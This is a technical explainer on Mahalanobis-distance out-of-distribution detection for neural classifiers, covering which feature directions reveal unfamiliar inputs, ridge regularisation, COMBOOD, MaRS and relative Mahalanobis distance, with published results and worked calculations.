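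The effect of a given ε depends on how the pixels are scaled. If preprocessing divides pixel values between 0 and 1 by a standard deviation of 0.25, a step of 0.01 in the network's input changes the original pixel by only 0.0025, less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. An ε copied from a paper with different preprocessing can therefore be several times too large or too small. The perturbation also changes the distances of familiar inputs, so a threshold set on unperturbed scores won't accept the intended share of them.

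## Which directions in feature space reveal unfamiliar inputs

On average over the training inputs, every principal direction contributes equally to the Mahalanobis distance, so the ten directions with the most variance out of 512 account for only about 2% of it.

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations along low-variance directions, and whether this helps depends on where unfamiliar inputs deviate. A 2020 analysis attributed nearly all of the method's detection performance to these directions, while a 2021 analysis found that they mostly add noise. Anyone building a detector has to decide which finding to follow, because adding a ridge term to the covariance matrix reduces the weight on these directions.

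### Street numbers and the low-variance directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the detector works even though its assumption that all classes share one covariance is implausible. A softmax classifier compares features with class weights by inner product, so each class's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in that class's direction. In a digit classifier with only two features, the classes spread in different directions, so ellipses of a single shape fitted them badly. Kamoi and Kobayashi guessed that the score relies on a property that appears only when there are many features.

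Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the first few principal directions of the features held most of the variance. A logistic regression classified 94.1% of images correctly using all 512 directions, 94.1% using only the first 9, and 20.5% using directions 10 to 512, where guessing gives 10%. They call the cutoff of 9 arbitrary, but it probably suffices because the means of ten classes lie in at most nine dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted.

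To see which directions detect unfamiliar inputs, they defined the partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums over a chosen subset S of the directions:

D_S(z) = Σ_{i∈S} yᵢ²/λᵢ.

The table gives the AUROC with street numbers as the OOD data. The marginal distance uses a single Gaussian without class labels.

| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| To the nearest class, all directions | 93.92 |
| To the nearest class, directions 10 to 512 | 94.05 |
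| To the nearest class, directions 1 to 9 | 88.09 |
| Marginal, all directions | 93.92 |
| Marginal, directions 10 to 512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean distance to the mean | 89.33 |

Feature directions that contribute almost nothing to classification were enough to detect images of street numbers, and using the class labels didn't improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis score doesn't measure the classifier's confidence, although Lee and colleagues had derived it from a softmax classifier.

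The two experiments use slightly different directions. For the classification test, Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the principal directions without subtracting class means, so the first nine include the differences between classes. The distance to the nearest class uses directions of spread within classes. The marginal distance on directions 10 to 512 uses the same type of directions as the classification test, and its result of 93.94% supports the same conclusion.

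The result is also less surprising because nine of the 512 terms make up under 2% of an average distance. Removing them could change the ranking only if street numbers deviated enormously along them. The experiment shows that the low-variance directions are enough to detect street numbers, but not that the high-variance directions are uninformative, since those nine terms alone still reached 88.09%.

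Kamoi and Kobayashi then compared the marginal and class-based distances on 18 combinations of network and OOD dataset. With the layer ensemble and input perturbation tuned on each OOD dataset, the two distances' scores never differed by more than 0.8 points. When the tuning data came from another dataset, the differences were large, and either distance could be better. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet tuned on street numbers and tested on LSUN, the marginal distance scored 76.7% and the class-based one 43.4%. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet tuned on LSUN and tested on street numbers, the marginal distance scored 78.8% and the class-based one 97.9%. Class labels also helped detect some adversarial images. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the class-based distance detected DeepFool images with an AUROC of 85.3%, against 73.5% for the marginal one.

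*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also argues for low-variance directions, based on how nearest-neighbour detectors behave. High-variance directions dominate an ordinary distance between feature vectors, so a small anomaly in the remaining directions barely changes it. The paper also notes that sensor noise appears mainly in those remaining directions, which suggests that a detector relying on them will react to a poor camera too.

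### CIFAR-10 images and the high-variance directions

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Jie Ren and colleagues split the distance in the same way for a harder problem, detecting CIFAR-10 images as OOD with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger average terms than CIFAR-100 test images. Along the other directions, the averages were about the same. The full distance had an AUROC of 75.0%.

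Ren and colleagues then computed the partial distance on the first d directions for every d. The AUROC rose to 79.72% at d = 76 and fell as they added more directions. Removing the top directions instead lowered the AUROC. They found the peak by searching on the test data, so 79.72% is the most anyone could get by choosing d in advance. The marginal distance, which had matched the full score on street numbers, reached only 52.88%.

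Directions in which the two datasets look alike make detection worse because each one adds random variation to the score. Ren and colleagues showed this with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two familiar classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension, the OOD inputs had means of −3 and +3 there, and every dimension had a standard deviation of 0.25. The first dimension alone separates familiar from OOD inputs almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis score over all 1,024 dimensions had an AUROC of 83.13%.

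A short calculation gives nearly the same number. For Gaussian features in d dimensions, the squared distance of a familiar input has mean d and variance 2d. Suppose an OOD input's mean is shifted, and let Δ be the sum over directions of the squared shift divided by the variance. Its squared distance has mean d + Δ and variance 2d + 4Δ. If both distances are roughly normal, then

AUROC ≈ Φ(Δ / √(4d + 4Δ)),

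where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the simulation, the OOD inputs lie 2 units from the nearest class mean, which is eight standard deviations, so Δ = 64. With d = 1,024, the formula gives Φ(0.97) = 83.4%.

The formula also shows how low-variance directions can be so effective on street numbers. If each of 512 directions has a squared shift of 0.2, too little to notice in any one of them, then Δ = 102 and the AUROC is 98%. Detection depends on the total squared shift relative to the square root of the number of directions, d. When d is large, adding a direction helps only if its squared shift is more than about half the average of those already in the sum.

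The marginal distance probably fell to 52.88% for a different reason. A single Gaussian can miss inputs that lie between classes, and the means of a hundred classes can spread over 99 directions. With the datasets swapped and the classifier trained on only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the marginal distance reached 83.81%, compared with 88.49% for the class-based score on a Wide ResNet.

### Does the near–far distinction explain the disagreement?

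Street numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in properties that vary little within the training set, such as background and texture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs share those properties and differ mainly in what they show. Far-OOD inputs may therefore show up in low-variance directions and near-OOD inputs in high-variance ones. The disagreement between the two studies can't establish this on its own, because they also used different networks and different numbers of classes.

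Some recent evidence in *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) supports part of the explanation. Shin and Kim argue that near-OOD inputs activate the directions typical of their predicted class much as familiar inputs do, and differ only in finer structure within those directions. To measure this, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each feature vector from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. For each class, they keep the 16 directions most active on its training images and fit a Gaussian in those directions with the class's own covariance. They then take the distance in the predicted class's 16 directions and add it at half weight to an existing score. The table gives near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet when the existing score is Mahalanobis++.

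| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ alone | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| With 16 random directions per class | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| With 16 most active directions, shared covariance | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| With 16 most active directions, class covariance | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| With each class's own principal directions | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |

Random directions didn't help, so the near-OOD signal is concentrated in directions that matter to the class, as Ren and colleagues found. The sparse autoencoder is optional, since principal directions computed per class did slightly better on two of the three networks. The choice of covariance mattered most on the ResNet-50, where the shared covariance gave almost no gain. On the two transformers, the extra term lowered far-OOD AUROC by about a point or less (93.29% to 92.26% on ViT-B/16).

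The network matters at least as much as the type of OOD input, however. Shin and Kim also report the plain Mahalanobis score, with ImageNet as the familiar data:

| Network | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.03 | 92.65 |
| Swin-T | 75.20 | 91.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.44 | 74.10 |

Near-OOD inputs were harder to detect for every network, by 14 to 19 points. But the ResNet-50 did worse on far-OOD inputs than the ViT-B/16 did on near-OOD ones. Müller and Hein report that on NINCO, a near-OOD test set, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on one network and 31.3% on a similar one.

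Ren and colleagues tested the plain Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. It scored 74.91% with a Wide ResNet trained from scratch, 67.19% with a pretrained vision transformer, and 94.42% after they fine-tuned that transformer on CIFAR-100. They suggest that fine-tuning makes most features informative about class, which would leave fewer directions to add noise.

In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz recomputed the FPR95 for several ImageNet models using only the first K or only the last K principal directions. Some models came close to their best result with a small K, and others needed most of the directions. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k got its best result mainly from its low-variance directions. The models differed even though they had the same familiar data, so a builder can't infer the useful directions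 from the type of OOD input alone.

Two further results don't fit a simple rule. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a score computed on the low-variance directions left over after principal component analysis did especially badly on far-OOD inputs, the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found. The comparison is loose because that score was a cosine similarity, which doesn't divide by the variance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) proposes that when a foreign object changes colour, the features move along high-variance directions, so the change adds too little to the Mahalanobis distance. For example, a shift of 3 along a direction with variance 9 adds only 1 to the squared distance, which is what a familiar input adds on average along that direction. Leaving out the low-variance directions would reduce noise but would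 not increase this shift's contribution.

Low-variance directions are valuable when the expected anomalies change something that stays nearly constant in the training features. If the anomalies only combine familiar elements in a new way, most of these directions add noise. The near–far distinction is useful, but it doesn't capture this difference.

### What a ridge term does to the signal

Adding a ridge r to make the covariance invertible changes the weight of a direction with variance λᵢ from 1/λᵢ to 1/(λᵢ + r), so the choice of r also determines how much the low-variance directions count. With r = 0.1, the weight of a direction with λ = 0.01 falls from 100 to about 9, while the weight of a direction with λ = 10 falls only from 0.1 to 0.099. The ridge multiplies each term by λᵢ/(λᵢ + r), so it acts as a gradual version of the partial distance, shrinking terms toward zero when their variance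 is well below r and leaving them nearly unchanged when it is well above.

A made-up example shows how this can help or hurt. Suppose 76 directions have variance 1 and 436 have variance 0.01. Near-OOD inputs add 0.5 on average to each of the 76 high-variance terms, and far-OOD inputs add 0.2 on average to each of the 436 low-variance terms. The table shows how far the average OOD score is above the average familiar score, in standard deviations of the familiar scores.

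| Ridge r | Weight of a direction with variance 0.01 | Near-OOD gap | Far-OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

A ridge of 0.1 more than doubles the near-OOD gap and nearly eliminates the far-OOD one. A ridge equal to the small variance is a reasonable compromise here, but the variances of real features fall off smoothly, so the best value is less obvious. Subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian, as in RMD, also reduces the noise and has no parameter to tune.

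A ridge also makes the scores of familiar inputs vary less. Janiak and colleagues write the squared distance as the squared Euclidean length of the deviation times a factor W = Σᵢ pᵢ/λᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the squared length along direction i and λᵢ is the eigenvalue, or variance, for that direction. For example, two familiar inputs might both have deviations of squared length 10. If the first deviation lies entirely along a direction with variance 1, its squared distance is 10. If the second is the same except that 0.1% of its squared length lies along a direction with variance 0.001, its squared distance is 20. Adding a ridge of r = 0.01 to each variance changes the two squared distances to 9.9 and 10.8. When Janiak and colleagues changed the eigenvalues and kept the directions fixed, the variation of W between familiar inputs changed greatly.

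The right size for the ridge r depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies every variance by 100, so a ridge copied from another model may be too small to matter or large enough to outweigh the covariance. Feature vectors of length one have a total variance of at most 1, so with 768 features the average variance is at most 0.0013. A ridge of 0.1 would then make the distance nearly Euclidean. Shin and Kim use 0.001 on features of length one, within their 16 directions per class.

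Expressing the ridge r as a multiple of the average variance λ̄ is safer. Shrinkage does this automatically, because shrinking by α ranks inputs exactly as a ridge of αλ̄/(1 − α) does. An α of 0.1 corresponds to a ridge of about 0.11λ̄, which is large compared with the smallest variances in most networks.

### COMBOOD: a strong ridge on different features

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, use a much heavier ridge, adding a constant C to every diagonal entry of the covariance. For each image, they record the largest and smallest value entering every activation layer, rather than the penultimate features, so a network with 50 activation layers would give 100 features. They transform these values to make their distributions more symmetric and standardise each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. They then fit one Gaussian without class labels and compute the regularised distance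 to its mean.

Because the features are standardised, the average variance is exactly 1. The chosen value, C = 1, therefore ranks inputs the same way as shrinkage with α = 0.5. In a comparison of values from 0 to infinity, where an infinite C gives the Euclidean distance, C = 1 worked well for all the networks and datasets tested. The comparison used test sets, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

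COMBOOD adds this distance to a second score based on the distance to the nearest training images in the penultimate features, scaled to length one. With md for the regularised distance before squaring, kd for the nearest-neighbour distance and n for the number of features, the combined confidence is

−√n log(kd) − md²/2 + constant,

and a low value marks an input as unfamiliar. Rajasekaran and colleagues report these AUROCs, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

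| Training data and test | Mahalanobis baseline | Regularised distance | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 58.6 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 67.5 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 55.4 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 72.7 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 68.3 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 89.2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

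The regularised distance beats the Mahalanobis baseline by a wide margin on CIFAR but loses to it on ImageNet. But the CIFAR-10 baseline is suspiciously weak. Zhang and colleagues measured 84.2% and 89.7% for the single-layer score on a ResNet-18, nearly matching the regularised distance. The baseline in the table is closer to their layer ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the regularised distance is still about 10 points or more above their single-layer score.

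The features changed along with the ridge, so these results can't show how much of any gain comes from the ridge. The ridge also doesn't solve near-OOD detection here. The nearest-neighbour score accounts for most of the performance in that setting, and on CIFAR-100 it does better alone than in combination.

### MaRS: weighting the reconstruction error

MaRS takes the opposite approach and concentrates on what remains after the main structure of the features is removed. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, developed it for medical images, where class labels may be scarce or noisy. The method has four steps:

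1. Take features from a frozen pretrained network, before its final normalisation layer.
2. Train a small autoencoder on the familiar features. It compresses each vector z to 128 numbers and rebuilds it as ẑ, and training minimises the squared error.
3. Compute the residual ρ = z − ẑ for the familiar inputs, and estimate a single covariance matrix Σ_ρ from these residuals.
4. Score a new input by ρᵀ Σ_ρ⁻¹ ρ.

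The usual reconstruction score is the squared length of the residual. Step 4 instead gives less weight to errors along directions that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly even for familiar inputs.

Di Salvo and colleagues tested the idea on microscope images of cells, using breast samples from a different kind of examination as far-OOD data. Fewer than a third of the residual's principal directions held over 90% of its variance. For each direction, they divided the average squared residual of the OOD images by that of the familiar images. This ratio averaged 1.64 times higher in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi saw the same pattern with street numbers, but the effect here is modest and comes from a single far-OOD pair.

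The table compares MaRS with three other scores on a small vision transformer. "Leftover length" is the squared length of the part of the feature vector outside the main principal directions.

| Score | Cells, new scanner | Cells, near-OOD | Cells, far-OOD | X-rays of children | New type of skin lesion | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover length | 92.09 | 82.92 | 100.00 | 92.90 | 57.25 | 85.03 |
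| Autoencoder, squared length | 86.48 | 77.80 | 99.87 | 92.73 | 50.90 | 81.56 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.56 | 83.80 | 99.99 | 93.09 | 57.24 | 85.34 |
| MaRS | 93.43 | 83.43 | 99.98 | 94.00 | 59.24 | 86.01 |

Weighting the residual by its covariance raised the autoencoder's average by 4.5 points. The resulting method, MaRS, leads Mahalanobis++ by only 0.7 points on average and is slightly behind it on near-OOD results. Di Salvo and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but they reused each Mahalanobis++ result to match three training runs of MaRS, so the fifteen pairs in the test come from only five datasets. MaRS has the practical advantage of needing no labels.

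The name "near-OOD" can mislead. The cells in that column come from other cancers, other species and other acquisition settings, so their images differ in appearance as well as content. The leftover length, which ignores the high-variance directions, detects them almost as well as Mahalanobis++. The skin lesions differ mainly in type, and every score in the table is close to chance on them.

MaRS worked worse on features taken after the network's final normalisation layer, while the other leading methods improved. Di Salvo and colleagues attribute this to normalisation evening out the variances, which would hide the differences between directions that MaRS relies on. Anyone using MaRS should therefore take the features from before that layer.

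### Finding the useful directions in a given model

The builder can repeat these analyses on a new model with little extra work, because the principal directions come from the covariance already estimated:

1. Take familiar inputs that played no part in the fit, and several kinds of stand-in anomaly of the sort used to choose the layer.
2. For each input, find the nearest class mean with the full distance, and compute the term yᵢ²/λᵢ for every direction.
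3. Average the terms over the familiar inputs. If the averages are well above 1 in the low-variance directions, the estimated variances there are too small, and some shrinkage is worthwhile whatever the anomalies look like.
4. Compute the AUROC of the partial distance on the first K directions and on the last K, for K = 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on, separately for each kind of anomaly.
5. Score the same inputs with the full distance and ridges of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the average variance.

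Step 4 should compare the terms for familiar and unfamiliar inputs by AUROC as well as by average, because AUROC also accounts for how much the terms vary between inputs. Janiak and colleagues found that one model had larger average differences than a related model in many directions, but its FPR95 was no better.

If AUROC for new classes peaks at a small K and falls as more directions are added, a ridge or a background Gaussian will probably help. If the last K directions detect changes in image quality nearly as well as all of them do, the ridge should stay as small as numerical stability allows. When both happen in the same model, no single ridge suits both kinds of anomaly. The builder can choose the ridge with the best worst-case AUROC, or keep two scores, one from the high-variance directions and one from the rest, with a stricter threshold on each.

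## Subtracting a background Gaussian for near-distribution inputs

A ridge or a partial distance can reduce the noise from uninformative directions, but the builder has to choose the ridge or cutoff before seeing the anomalies that determine its best value. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren et al., 2021) proposes a correction with no parameters to tune. It subtracts a second Mahalanobis distance, measured to a background Gaussian fitted to all the training features without class labels. The difference is the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

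### Computing it

1. Fit the class means μ̂_c and the shared covariance Σ̂ as before.
2. From the same N feature vectors, compute the overall mean μ̂₀ and the covariance around it, Σ̂₀ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ̂₀)(zᵢ − μ̂₀)ᵀ.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the distance D_c(z) to every class mean using Σ̂, and the distance D₀(z) to the overall mean using Σ̂₀.
4. The score is RMD(z) = min_c D_c(z) − D₀(z). As before, higher means less familiar.

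D₀ is the same for every class, so subtracting it never changes which class is nearest. Σ̂₀ can be computed from the same running totals as Σ̂, and with 512 features the background Gaussian adds only 2.1 MB and about 131,000 multiplications per input.

The earlier two-class example shows the effect. Class A has mean (0, 0), class B has mean (6, 0), and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The overall mean is (3, 0), and the overall variances are 13 and 0.25.

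| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean of A | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (14, 0) | 16 | 9.31 | 6.69 |

The points (0, 2) and (14, 0) are equally far from their nearest class, but RMD ranks only the second as unusual. Along the second feature, the background Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the class Gaussians, so the two distances rise together and their difference stays the same. Along the first feature, the background Gaussian is wider than the class Gaussians, so subtracting the background distance leaves most of the class distance.

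Negative scores are normal. Over the training inputs, the distance to an input's own class and the distance to the background both average exactly d, the number of features, so the RMD to an input's own class averages zero. A different average on the training set suggests a bug.

### Why the difference is a likelihood ratio

The logarithm of the density of class c is

log p_c(z) = −½ D_c(z) − ½ log det Σ̂ − (d/2) log 2π,

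and the background density p₀ has the same form with D₀ and Σ̂₀. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by −2 gives

D_c(z) − D₀(z) = −2 log(p_c(z) / p₀(z)) + log(det Σ̂₀ / det Σ̂).

The last term is the same for every input and class because the classes share one covariance. Ranking inputs by RMD therefore gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by their largest log-likelihood ratio.

The ratio measures how much better the best-fitting class describes the input than the training set as a whole does. Ren and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on generative models, where an input's raw density had proved unreliable and dividing it by a background model's density had helped. They also tried it with normalising flows, neural networks that turn a simple density into a more flexible one. For a CIFAR-100 model tested against CIFAR-10, the subtraction raised the flows' AUROC from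 76.10% to 78.34%. So the idea isn't specific to Gaussians, though RMD with plain Gaussians did better on the same test, at 81.01%.

### The simulation worked by hand

In the simulation from the previous section, only the first of the 1,024 features is useful. The familiar classes have means of −1 and +1 on that feature, the OOD inputs have means of −3 and +3, and every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25. The first feature adds 64 on average to the distance of an OOD input, but the whole distance has a standard deviation of about 45 for familiar inputs and 48 for OOD inputs, so the AUROC was only 83%.

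In the other 1,023 features, the background Gaussian matches the class Gaussians apart from a small estimation error, so their contributions cancel in RMD. In the first feature, the background has mean 0 and variance 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625, because it includes the variance between the classes. For a familiar input, the class term and the background term both average 1, so the score averages 0. For an OOD input, the class term averages 65 and the background term 8.5, so the score averages about 56. The scores now have a standard deviation of 1.4 for familiar inputs and 15 for OOD inputs, so with 200 test inputs of each kind they are very unlikely to overlap. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 100%.

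Their appendix wrongly attributes this result to an OOD input having nearly equal class and background log-densities because neither Gaussian fits it. Both densities are low, but they are far from equal. An input at 3 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean and only 2.9 from the background mean. The log-ratio in the first feature averages about +1.4 for familiar inputs and −27 for OOD ones. In the appendix's histogram, OOD inputs have clearly positive RMD and familiar inputs lie around zero, which agrees with this calculation.

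### What the subtraction cancels

The cancellation in the simulation is a general property of the fitted Gaussians. The overall covariance is the sum of the spread within classes and the spread between class means:

Σ̂₀ = Σ̂ + B, where B = Σ_c (N_c/N)(μ̂_c − μ̂₀)(μ̂_c − μ̂₀)ᵀ.

A linear change of coordinates turns Σ̂ into the identity matrix and B into a diagonal matrix with entries bᵢ. Each bᵢ is the variance of the class means along direction i, in units of the variance within classes. Measured from the overall mean, let yᵢ be the input's coordinate along that direction and m_{c,i} the coordinate of class c's mean. Then

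D_c(z) − D₀(z) = Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − m_{c,i})² − yᵢ² / (1 + bᵢ) ].

If bᵢ is zero, every class mean has coordinate 0 in that direction, so the term is yᵢ² − yᵢ² = 0 however extreme the input is. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions around the overall mean, so at most C − 1 terms can be nonzero. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features, RMD depends on at most nine coordinates, and at least 503 cancel. For a CIFAR-100 classifier of the same width, it depends on at most 99.

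The formula also shows when the subtraction should help with new classes. Suppose the features within each class are Gaussian and the class means also follow a Gaussian. A new class that fits this pattern has the same average background distance as the known ones, so subtracting it changes the noise in the scores but not the gap between their averages. For a familiar input, each direction adds a variance of 2 to the plain distance and 4bᵢ/(1 + bᵢ) to the RMD, so the subtraction reduces the noise where bᵢ is below 1 and increases it where bᵢ is above 1.

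With 768 features, for example, the plain distance of familiar inputs has a standard deviation of 39. If bᵢ is the same in every direction, the standard deviation of RMD is 17 when the class means vary little compared with the inputs within a class (bᵢ = 0.1) and 50 when the classes are well separated (bᵢ = 4). In the second case, the subtraction makes detection harder. RMD should therefore help most when the network hasn't learned to separate these particular classes, as when a builder uses features from a pretrained model without fine-tuning it.

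Another way to drop directions is to project the features onto their main principal directions before scoring. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that using one projection for all inputs broadly improved detection scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a separate projection for each predicted class worked better. Unlike RMD, this method requires choosing how much variance to keep.

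### The 2021 results

Ren and colleagues tested RMD on images, DNA and text. The DNA data are 250-letter sequences from ten familiar classes of bacteria and sixty unfamiliar ones. The text data are requests to an assistant, and the detector must flag those outside the supported intents. The from-scratch models are a Wide ResNet for images and a small convolutional network for DNA. The table gives AUROC in percent. Models without fine-tuning have no classifier for these classes, so they have no softmax baseline.

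| Model | Familiar and OOD data | Plain distance | RMD | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| From scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| From scratch | Genomics | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| Pretrained vision transformer | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
| Pretrained CLIP | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 71.40 | 81.83 | – |
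| Pretrained BERT | Genomics | 48.46 | 60.36 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | Intents | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 99.87 | 98.82 | 99.50 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Genomics | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Intents | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |

For the from-scratch models, RMD was 1 to 16 points better than the plain distance but only 0.4 to 2.5 points better than the softmax baseline, so the subtraction mostly brought a weak detector up to the level of a score that needs no extra fitting. Ren and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller of these leads could be chance.

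The case for RMD is stronger on pretrained models without fine-tuning, which have no softmax score to use instead. RMD gained 3 to 16.5 points on every test of these models, with the largest gain on intents. This is also where the noise calculation above predicts the most benefit.

After fine-tuning, RMD did worse than the plain distance on both image tests and on intents. This is expected if fine-tuning makes most features informative, as Ren and colleagues suggested. The vision transformer has 768 features, and the means of 100 classes span at most 99 directions, so RMD cancels at least 669 directions regardless of how much signal they carry. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, which has only 10 classes, it cancels at least 759.

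The table above leaves out another pretrained network, BiT, whose results probably contain a copying error. Its figures for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 are 81.37% and 84.60% both before and after fine-tuning, although those for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 changed a lot.

### How the plain distance drifts during training

The plain distance's poor genomics results depend on when training stops. Ren and colleagues tracked both scores while they trained the convolutional network. After 50,000 steps, the plain distance had an AUROC of 66.19%, and the network's accuracy was 88.59% on training sequences and 82.20% on test sequences. After 500,000 steps, training accuracy had risen to 99.96% and test accuracy to 85.71%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%. RMD's AUROC rose with accuracy and levelled off when accuracy did.

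One likely cause is overfitting. A network that classifies nearly every training sequence correctly probably packs each class's training features more tightly than the features of new sequences. The covariance estimated from the training features is then too small for any new input, so the distances of new inputs become large and noisy. In directions the classes share, the background covariance is too small by the same amount, so RMD cancels this noise.

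Fine-tuning BERT on the same data gave a similar drop. The plain distance peaked at 77.49% early on, when test accuracy was 83.97%, and finished at 55.87%. RMD finished at 72.04%, with a test accuracy of 89.84%. The early checkpoint with the plain distance therefore detected OOD inputs about five points better than the final model with RMD, but its test accuracy was about six points lower. Finding that checkpoint requires OOD data, and few builders would give up that much accuracy. For a model trained to near-perfect training accuracy, comparing RMD with the plain distance is a low-compute way to check for this problem.

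### Inputs that RMD misses

Because RMD cancels the directions that the classes share, it can't detect an input that is unusual only in those directions. Suppose the OOD inputs in the simulation matched the in-distribution inputs in the first feature but were shifted by ten standard deviations in the second. The shift would add 100 to their plain distance, giving an AUROC of about 93%. It would also add 100 to their background distance, so RMD's AUROC would be 50%, however large the shift.

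Far-OOD inputs often differ from the training data along directions that carry almost no information about the class. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that street numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs along hundreds of such directions. The 2021 tests of relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) contained only near-OOD data, so they couldn't show its weakness on far-OOD inputs.

Later tests with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data do show a small loss for RMD. Müller and Hein averaged the AUROC over several OOD datasets, most of them far-OOD. RMD scored 0.6 to 1.2 points lower than the plain distance on four of five networks, and three points higher on the fifth, a ResNet-18 (89.92% against 86.87%). On two other ResNets, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls features of the same class together, the plain distance reached only 59.00% and 64.21%, while RMD reached 94.46% and 94.72%. Scaling the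 features to length one raised the scores to 96.80% and 96.77%.

### Comparisons on ImageNet models

Müller and Hein also made the broadest comparison, testing 44 networks in 2025 with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The table gives the average FPR95, where lower is better. "Normalised" means they scaled every feature vector to length one before fitting, as in Mahalanobis++.

| Test data | Plain distance | RMD | Normalised distance | Normalised RMD |
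|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 62.5 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Far-OOD | 29.1 | 30.5 | 23.0 | 29.3 |
| All five datasets | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 | 38.9 |

On near-OOD inputs, RMD lowered the FPR95 of 35 of the 44 networks and reduced the average by 3.7 points. Normalising the features reduced the average by 9.6 points, and also subtracting the background did not improve it further. A familiar input with an unusually long feature vector tends to be far from both its class mean and the overall mean, so the subtraction probably corrects part of the problem that normalising removes.

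On far-OOD inputs, RMD raised the FPR95 of 20 networks and lowered that of 24. Three ResNets account for the worse average:

| Network | Near-OOD: plain | Near-OOD: RMD | Far-OOD: plain | Far-OOD: RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 64.6 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1 | 62.8 | 27.7 | 50.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 26.5 | 45.9 |

The subtraction improved near-OOD detection by more than ten points on each network but made far-OOD detection much worse. The number of features may explain part of this. These ResNets have 2,048 features, and the means of the 1,000 ImageNet classes span at most 999 directions, so RMD cancels more than half of the feature space. A vision transformer with 768 features has enough classes for RMD to keep every direction. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because RMD slightly improved far-OOD detection on three EfficientNets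 that have 1,280 features.

The normalised distance and the normalised RMD tie on near-OOD data, but the effect of the subtraction differs between two groups of models. It lowered the FPR95, by 1 to 4 points, for 16 of the 20 networks that Müller and Hein list without a pretraining set larger than ImageNet, but raised it for 19 of the 24 networks pretrained on larger collections, such as ImageNet-21k. With normalised features, then, the subtraction is worth trying mainly for a network trained only on in-distribution data.

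The 2026 revision of *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* compares the same four scores on 12 transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaged over five OOD datasets, the FPR95 was 37.2% for both the plain distance and RMD, 36.0% for the normalised distance and 36.1% for the normalised RMD. RMD was better than the plain distance on seven models and worse on five, by at most 2.7 points either way. None of the models is a ResNet, so the large far-OOD failures don't appear.

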